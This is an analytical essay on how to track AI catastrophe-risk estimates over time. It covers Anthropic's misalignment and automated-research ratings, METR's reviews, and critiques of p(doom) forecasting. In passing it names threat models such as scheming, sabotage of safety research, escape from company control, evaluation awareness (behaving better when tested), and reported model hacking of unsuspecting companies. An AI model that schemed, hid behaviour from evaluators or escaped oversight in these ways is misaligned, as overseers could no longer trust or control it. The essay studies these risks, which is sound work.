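The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judges that the jump from Opus 4.6 to the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was as large as several ordinary releases combined. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also wrote that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, which suggests it thought safety could fall behind capabilities.

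In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety. The summary first rated the alignment risk "low", but on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Anyone tracking the ratings from the uncorrected summary would have recorded a rise in risk that was only an editing mistake.

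Seven weeks later the rating did change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July and rates the misalignment risk as "low". Its misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Members of Congress had written to the company about three such incidents four days before the report came out. In their letter, released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they complain that Anthropic's models had hacked unsuspecting companies without Anthropic's knowledge.

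In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and said the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures. By mid-November the company had not published a newer risk report. The next one is due by mid-February 2027.

| Date | Main models assessed | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
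| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (corrected from "low") |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| After August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Low |

Greater uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if the models are no more dangerous than before. Suppose a company was sure that its models carried a 0.1% risk. After some surprising incidents, it still thinks 0.1% is the most likely figure, but it now sees a 10% chance that the true risk is 2%. Its overall estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. A very small risk can turn out to be many times larger than expected, but it can't fall below zero, so uncertainty tends to raise the estimate.

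The August change may therefore have mostly corrected what Anthropic thought it knew. It is still a bad sign for whether safety is keeping pace, because as Anthropic's models improved, the company became less sure how dangerous they were.

### The calculation behind the August rating

In August, Anthropic also set out its misalignment argument more formally. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after accounting for safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, a computation counts as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model. Hidden scheming counts even when the resulting answer looks harmless.

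Anthropic divides misalignment into a known part and an unknown part. The unknown part may be pervasive, which means that it affects a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated.

The company argues for the size of each factor in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation would work. In the table, "harm" is the chance of a catastrophe if nothing stops the model.

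| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |

The total is 0.09%. Much of it depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning that doesn't show in their visible reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If models with such capabilities were five times as likely to have undetected pervasive misalignment, and safeguards then left 90% of the harm unmitigated, the middle row would rise to 0.45% and the total to 0.49%, more than five times the original figure.

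Mowshowitz points out that the breakdown is true by definition, so the rating can be no better than the judgements that go into it. He accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in these models, but he rejects Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if it exists, because misalignment that has escaped every test has probably escaped the safeguards too. This seems right, and it means nobody should estimate the last factor from how well the safeguards handle ordinary misbehaviour.

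He also doubts that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The report examines eight, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, corrupted training data for future models and escape from the company's control. Good defences against these eight may be little evidence of safety from a danger that engineers didn't foresee.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claims alone would have supported a rating of "very low", and that the company moved to "low" only to allow for uncertainty. He agrees with that adjustment.

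### Automated research and weapons

The company-wide reports also rate the danger from automated research, in which AI speeds up a field such as weapons development or AI development faster than the rest of the world can adapt. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, describes the rating as unchanged, but METR's reviews of the February report give the February rating as "very low". According to the same summary, Anthropic was less sure of its August rating because models had begun to max out its best tests.

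Two categories cover chemical and biological weapons. The first covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapons. The second covers help for expert teams developing new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

Anthropic had to revise an earlier rating in the first category. Its safeguards include classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the safeguard, until April 2026. Anthropic therefore based its February report on better protection than it had. In August, it disclosed the gap and changed the February rating to a less reassuring one, though no higher than "low".

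The published rating and the actual danger changed at different times. Whatever extra risk the gap created began in May 2025 and ended in April 2026, but the rating worsened four months later. Economists have a similar problem with growth figures, which statistical agencies often revise, so they keep both the original and the corrected figures. Anyone tracking AI risk should also keep both versions of a company's ratings, because the first version shows what the company believed when it made its decisions.

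### METR's verdicts

METR has broadly agreed with the ratings it has reviewed but has often found fault with the arguments for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, because a model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, and suspected there was more. According to METR (2026), its reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version.

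METR was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence depends on developers noticing incidents, which they don't always do.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of the work itself.

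METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section's argument did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating, even after METR reviewed a new version with changes Anthropic had prepared. METR would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

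The first review of the August report came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

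On 5 November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

These reviews are good evidence that the ratings were not wildly optimistic, because METR saw private material and was willing to criticise it. They are much weaker evidence that a risk is "very low" rather than "low". METR accepted both ratings at different times, and sometimes relied on evidence that Anthropic had not used. Two groups can easily agree on such broad labels while having quite different probabilities in mind.

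### The warning threshold

The threshold METR had in mind concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are now two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the overall pace of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

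In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

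The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate for October, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. An honest summary of such evidence would be "about two". Anthropic's phrase "less than two" was defensible, but it probably made the threshold seem further away than it was.

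Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms which missing evidence mattered. The redactions may be justified, since publishing the methods could increase the danger, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

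On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus, an investor document filed with the US securities regulator, that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to the filing, Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

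Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. A forecast gives earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

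The latest risk rating for automated research was still "low", so someone who followed only the ratings would have missed this news. The rating can be low even though the threshold has been met, because the rating describes the models that Anthropic already has, while meeting the threshold means that the danger may soon grow quickly.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026 and now requires a review at each stage as a model moves from research to staff use to release. In November it announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, that will work inside the company as assessors. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

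Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The company tests its models against these levels and publishes the results for major releases.

Safety cases and capability levels can both help a company decide whether to go ahead with a particular model, but neither automatically produces a rating of total risk that readers can follow over time. A safety case supports a claim about one system in one use. A capability level can show that a model has become more dangerous to release without protection, but the remaining risk also depends on how good the protection is. Anthropic's ratings, though vague, are a more direct attempt to measure total risk.

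### Problems with reading the ratings as a trend

Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk rose in April 2026, though not by enough to change the label, and again in August. Because the company also changed what it was rating, these increases don't necessarily show that safety fell slightly behind.

In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company had explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. Narrowing the definition should lower the rating, but the rating rose, so it might have risen more under the original definition.

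Anthropic has also changed its thresholds, rewriting the one for automated research and narrowing the one for new biological and chemical weapons to cases where AI replaces scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some revisions are sensible, because the early definitions were crude. A company could keep its ratings comparable over time by applying both the old and the new definition in at least one report.

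The ratings also cover only the risk from existing models, including any harm those models might do by interfering with their successors. This makes them closer to a yearly hazard rate than to an estimate of the danger from AI over the coming decades, so they could correctly stay "low" until a sudden jump in capability.

When companies rate risk in words, it is hard to tell how much the risk has changed. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred thousand and another one in a hundred. The uncertainty grows when a rating combines several such phrases. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 1% to 10%, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work leave between 25% and 45% of the harm unmitigated. The product then lies between 0.25% and 4.5%, an 18-fold range that doesn't include uncertainty about the size of the harm.

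In April, Anthropic had to qualify its label because it wanted to report a higher risk that still counted as "very low". It could attach a range of probabilities to each label without claiming to know the exact figure. A rise from 0.01–0.1% to 0.1–1% would be much more informative than a change from "very low" to "low".

Each report could also re-rate an older model, such as Opus 4.6, using current knowledge. This would help show whether the August increase came from better knowledge of the risks or from more dangerous models. The correction to the February weapons rating shows that such a revision is possible.

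Another problem is that the company rates itself. Under its policy, Anthropic's specialists write each report, separate internal reviewers comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The policy's February version required outside review only if a report was significantly redacted and covered a model powerful enough to transform research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not for the August report.

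Anthropic has an obvious interest in a reassuring rating, particularly while it prepares to sell shares, but it raised its own risk rating twice in 2026 and disclosed embarrassing failures. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because they revealed so much that the company could have kept quiet. Distortion is more likely in the many small judgements that outsiders cannot check, such as whether an estimate just under two should count as "less than two".

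### One company's risk and the world's

Even a perfectly accurate rating of Anthropic's models would cover only part of the risk from AI. Suppose four careful companies each have a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, a fifth has a 5% risk, and these risks are independent. The total risk is 1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 5.4%. If one of the careful companies halved its risk, the total would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. If the fifth company halved its risk instead, the total would fall to about 2.9%.

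Anthropic distinguishes absolute risk, the danger that remains from a company's systems after its safeguards, from marginal risk, the danger those systems add to a world where other companies' systems exist anyway. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping absolute risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The 2026 version drops that unconditional commitment and separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

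The argument has some merit, but marginal risk would be a poor measure of whether the world is getting safer. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and criminals with access to any of them have a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack this year. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would use another and the chance would still be 1%, so every company could truthfully report that its marginal risk was zero.

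Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small. If it relies heavily on a marginal argument to go ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. It must also publish a comparison with its competitors if it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high.

Measuring the world's risk would require assessing many developers against the same standard. The nearest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed all four companies over the same month, so differences in timing or in the companies' own definitions could not distort the comparison. No other developers took part, including any in China.

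## How far the estimates can be checked

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called that figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He added that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing.

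Hinton has also said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), and he called his own estimate a "wild guess" (Fortune, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). According to a Chinese news report, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed reasonable and 1% would be foolish, but that nobody knows how to calculate the probability (凤凰网科技, *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026).

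Even Hinton's opinion alone would be hard to track. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's nickname for such estimates, lists him at about 50%. He also told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it could come within ten. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, and over ten years it is about 1.05% a year, so the yearly risk can triple while the overall estimate stays at 10%.

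### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on these estimates. They accept forecasting as research and its use by companies. But they argue that a government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, has to justify the ban to the people it burdens. The forecaster must therefore be able to explain the number to a sceptic, and they see only three ways to do that.

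One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing different data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have suggested extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

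Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to one large enough to end civilisation, which nobody has seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and government policy, which follow no comparable laws. One reader of the essay added that astronomers can calculate the asteroid risk by assuming that nobody intervenes. The reader argued that AI risk has no such baseline, because AI exists only if people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it a good product.

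The estimates therefore rest on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

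This argument is strongest against estimates of the risk of losing control of AI. It is weaker against estimates of misuse risk, because ransomware attacks and disease outbreaks have happened before, and a randomised trial can measure how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

### Measuring skill on rare events

A forecaster's good track record does little to support an unexplained estimate if the earlier questions have little in common with the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections accurately and now announces that aliens will land within a year. The election record would persuade nobody to believe the new forecast.

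They also argue that no realistic track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

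G's minimum is ε, here 0.01. G makes mistakes on only a fraction ε of the events, and the mistakes are small. They worsen G's average score over all events by about ε²/4 (0.000025) under the logarithmic score and about ε³/3 (0.0000003) under the Brier score. Luck gives individual scores a variance of roughly 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). G's disadvantage can be detected only when this error is well below it, which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

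These totals are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the luck comes from everyday questions on which both are equally good. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and that luck would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, with only about 1,000 of them on events below 1%.

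Gross exaggeration would show up even sooner. Suppose someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance. If those estimates are right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none does, that is decent evidence that 1% was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

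But human extinction is a single event. A forecaster's record on 300 coups and bank failures could show that they overestimate the probability of rare events in general, without showing how well they judge AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions already settled was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-run risk.

### What uneventful years reveal

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The first estimate implies a 99.0% chance (0.999¹⁰) of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰). Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1.

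Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower rate a 52% chance, and their estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.55% to 0.53%. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the higher rate by 10 to 1.

Even this calculation overstates how much can be learned from years without a catastrophe, because it assumes a constant yearly risk although AI systems change every few months. If most of the danger comes with a transition to much more capable systems, the absence of a catastrophe before then is almost no evidence of how dangerous the transition will be.

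### Gaps between forecasters and changes over time

Forecasters' estimates differ from each other far more than they change over time. The table compares some of the gaps between groups with some of the recorded changes.

| Comparison | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts and superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% and 0.0001% | 200 |
| AI experts and superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
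| Concerned people and sceptics, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | 170 |
| The same concerned people, before and after their 2023 project | 25% and 20% | 1.25 |
| The same sceptics, before and after | 0.10% and 0.12% | 1.2 |
| The same forecasters of a 2028 outbreak, three months apart | 0.3% and 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Metaculus users, AI catastrophe by 2100, June 2022 and September 2023 | 3.06% and 6.16% | 2 |

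Halving the risk over a decade would be a great success for safety work, but a survey that recruits new people each time could easily miss it. If the AI experts' answers roughly follow a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, their 48-fold range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.25 steps. With 29 experts in each round, as in the tournament, only a change of more than fourfold would be statistically significant. Detecting a halving would take about 130 experts in each round.

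Surveying the same people each time removes the lasting differences between them from the comparison. If each person's answer drifts between rounds with a standard deviation of a factor of two, 29 people are enough to detect a relative change of about 30%, and 339 people (the size of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) are enough to detect one of about 8%. That precision would be good enough for most purposes, though a year of work that cut the risk from 5% to 4.8% would go undetected.

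A constant bias also doesn't distort the trend in a fixed panel's estimates. If the members always overstate the risk tenfold, they will report a fall from 1% to 0.5% as a fall from 10% to 5%, which is still a halving. But some biases change over time, and these can distort the trend.

### Biases that a fixed panel keeps

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how quickly a group's estimates can shift. The event was a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed by a discussion that included counterarguments. Over about an hour, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

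A tracker following these 89 people would have recorded a highly significant rise in risk over the evening, although AI had not become more dangerous. Some may have felt social pressure even though the voting was anonymous. Familiarity with the subject seems to make people less likely to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about it raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

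News can shift a whole panel's estimates in the same way. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and the warning made headlines. A panel surveyed that week might well have raised its estimates, even though one more researcher's opinion is weak evidence. This is a guess, since nobody tested it.

Selection bias affects who joins a panel. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found that experts tend to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. When asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers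 averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57.

The survey can't show whether worry led people into safety work or the work made them worried. Either way, people with these different outlooks will probably interpret the same discovery differently, so the mix of outlooks on a panel can affect how its estimates change over time as well as how high they are.

Published medians may also act as an anchor. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters in future tournaments will start from the 2022 results and make small adjustments. If panelists privately came to think the risk had fallen from 4% to 2%, but gave the last published median 70% of the weight in each answer, the next median would be 3.4%, and after three rounds it would still be about 2.7%. The spread of answers would also shrink, which could be mistaken for growing agreement.

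Anchoring of this kind is plausible but unproven. Two panels gave a median of 0.3% for a major outbreak in 2028, which may reflect anchoring or similar judgements of the evidence. Organisers could test for anchoring by showing the earlier median to a random half of a panel.

There is even less evidence on signalling, and it conflicts on whether public estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high estimate has become a way for members of the AI safety community to show their commitment. According to 凤凰网科技, Coxon says many executives and senior researchers sound measured in public but express fear in private, which would make public estimates too low. Comparing signed and anonymous answers from the same people would help settle this.

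Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. If someone is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, they get the best expected score by answering about 0.5%, fifty times the value they think most likely. But 0.5% is the correct average of those beliefs, so the example isn't evidence that the score inflates estimates.

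They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That may be fair in a debate about laws, but a tracker needs to account for errors in both directions. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues for distrusting very low estimates because the arguments behind them may be wrong. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, which was the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1% if this one does. The possibility of a flaw adds one in 100,000, so the total risk is about eleven times the original estimate.

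### When decisions depend on the estimates

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Safety benchmarks are already vulnerable to this, since developers can raise many of the scores just by making models more capable. Most of what follows about estimates of catastrophic risk is conjecture, because few important decisions have depended on them so far.

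Surveys would be easy to distort. Safety researchers could overstate the risk if funding rose with the estimates, and industry researchers could understate it to avoid regulation. Few people would have to do this to change the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 47% of the 1,321 people asked the general question about extinction gave an answer of 10% or more. If about 40 others had raised their answers to 10%, the median would have risen from 5% to 10%.

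Each member of a panel has more influence. If a law imposed strict rules whenever the median passed 5%, a panelist who thought the risk was 4% but wanted the rules could answer 6% to help trigger them. If the question were about 2100, scoring the forecasts would not expose this. Panelists would be most tempted to misreport when the median was close to the threshold, which is also when honest answers would matter most.

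Company ratings already feed into decisions about releasing models. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating twice in 2026, which is evidence against crude manipulation. But it kept releasing models, so these cases don't show how the company would behave if a higher rating meant taking a product off the market. It also narrowed some of its definitions that year. It may have had good reasons, but a company under pressure could make the same changes to keep its rating down.

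A rule that penalized companies for high risk ratings could also discourage them from looking for problems. Anthropic's rating rose in August 2026 after the company disclosed security incidents. If the company had never found those incidents, its rating presumably would not have risen.

Estimates can affect the risk even if everyone is honest. If an estimate of 10% led governments to adopt rules that cut the risk to 2%, the next estimate would be much lower and the first might look alarmist. To avoid that impression, forecasters would have to record what they thought would happen without new rules.

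### Testing the replies

Defenders of risk estimates point out that decisions imply probabilities anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using rough and disputed probabilities.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if the risk is above 0.02%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is assuming the risk is lower. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' estimate of 3% are both above that threshold, so the eightfold gap between them doesn't affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both estimates could be far too high. Even so, estimates that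 differ too much to be used for tracking may still be precise enough for some decisions.

The critics have implicit estimates of their own. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% risk estimate as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which works out at roughly 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Molly Hickman of Metaculus asks "by how much?" in her reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers objected that such policies should also work if the risk is high.

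The blogger Scott Alexander defends such probabilities more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a number is clearer than "very unlikely", which could describe both a trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to another galaxy. He also argues that giving a number doesn't mean claiming knowledge, because 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin with an unknown bias. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this and say their objection is practical.

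The difference between the two coins matters a lot for tracking, though. After ten heads in a row, the estimate for the fair coin is still 50%, but the estimate for the coin of unknown bias should rise to about 92% if every bias was equally likely at the start. Estimates of AI risk are more like the estimate for the second coin because they rest on little evidence, so even a sensible forecaster may change them sharply after a few new findings.

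Hickman argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from seeing how forecasts change over time, and that it would be a good sign if a repeat of the 2022 tournament gave different numbers. Her example is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one case, though an impressive one, and forecasters had new evidence every week and an answer within three months.

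Hickman's example about AI, however, uses inconsistent probabilities. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. (Hickman calls this a tenfold change, but it is a thousandfold.) A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. If a forecasting professional can make this mistake, panelists answering dozens of questions surely do too.

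If the direction of change is more reliable than the level, groups that disagree about the level should still move the same way. Between 2025 and 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. Estimates of risk did not move together. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's estimate fell while the sceptics' rose. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly. The argument for trusting direction over level is therefore better supported for capabilities than for risk.

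Combining forecasts reduces error, as the tournament's settled questions showed, but only the error that forecasters don't share. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 339 forecasts is typically off by about 0.27 points. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 3.5 points, no better than the average of two forecasts with independent errors. Adding more forecasters from the same circle would hardly improve the average.

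The last reply is that counts of papers, staff or money are even worse measures. Over a decade this seems right, because a large change in risk would probably affect a well-run panel's estimates, while the number of papers could double whether risk rose or fell. Over a single year, neither measure is likely to show whether safety kept pace. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs or military spending, because forecasters can build a real track record on them. Such forecasts can still mislead if the milestone is poorly defined. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams.
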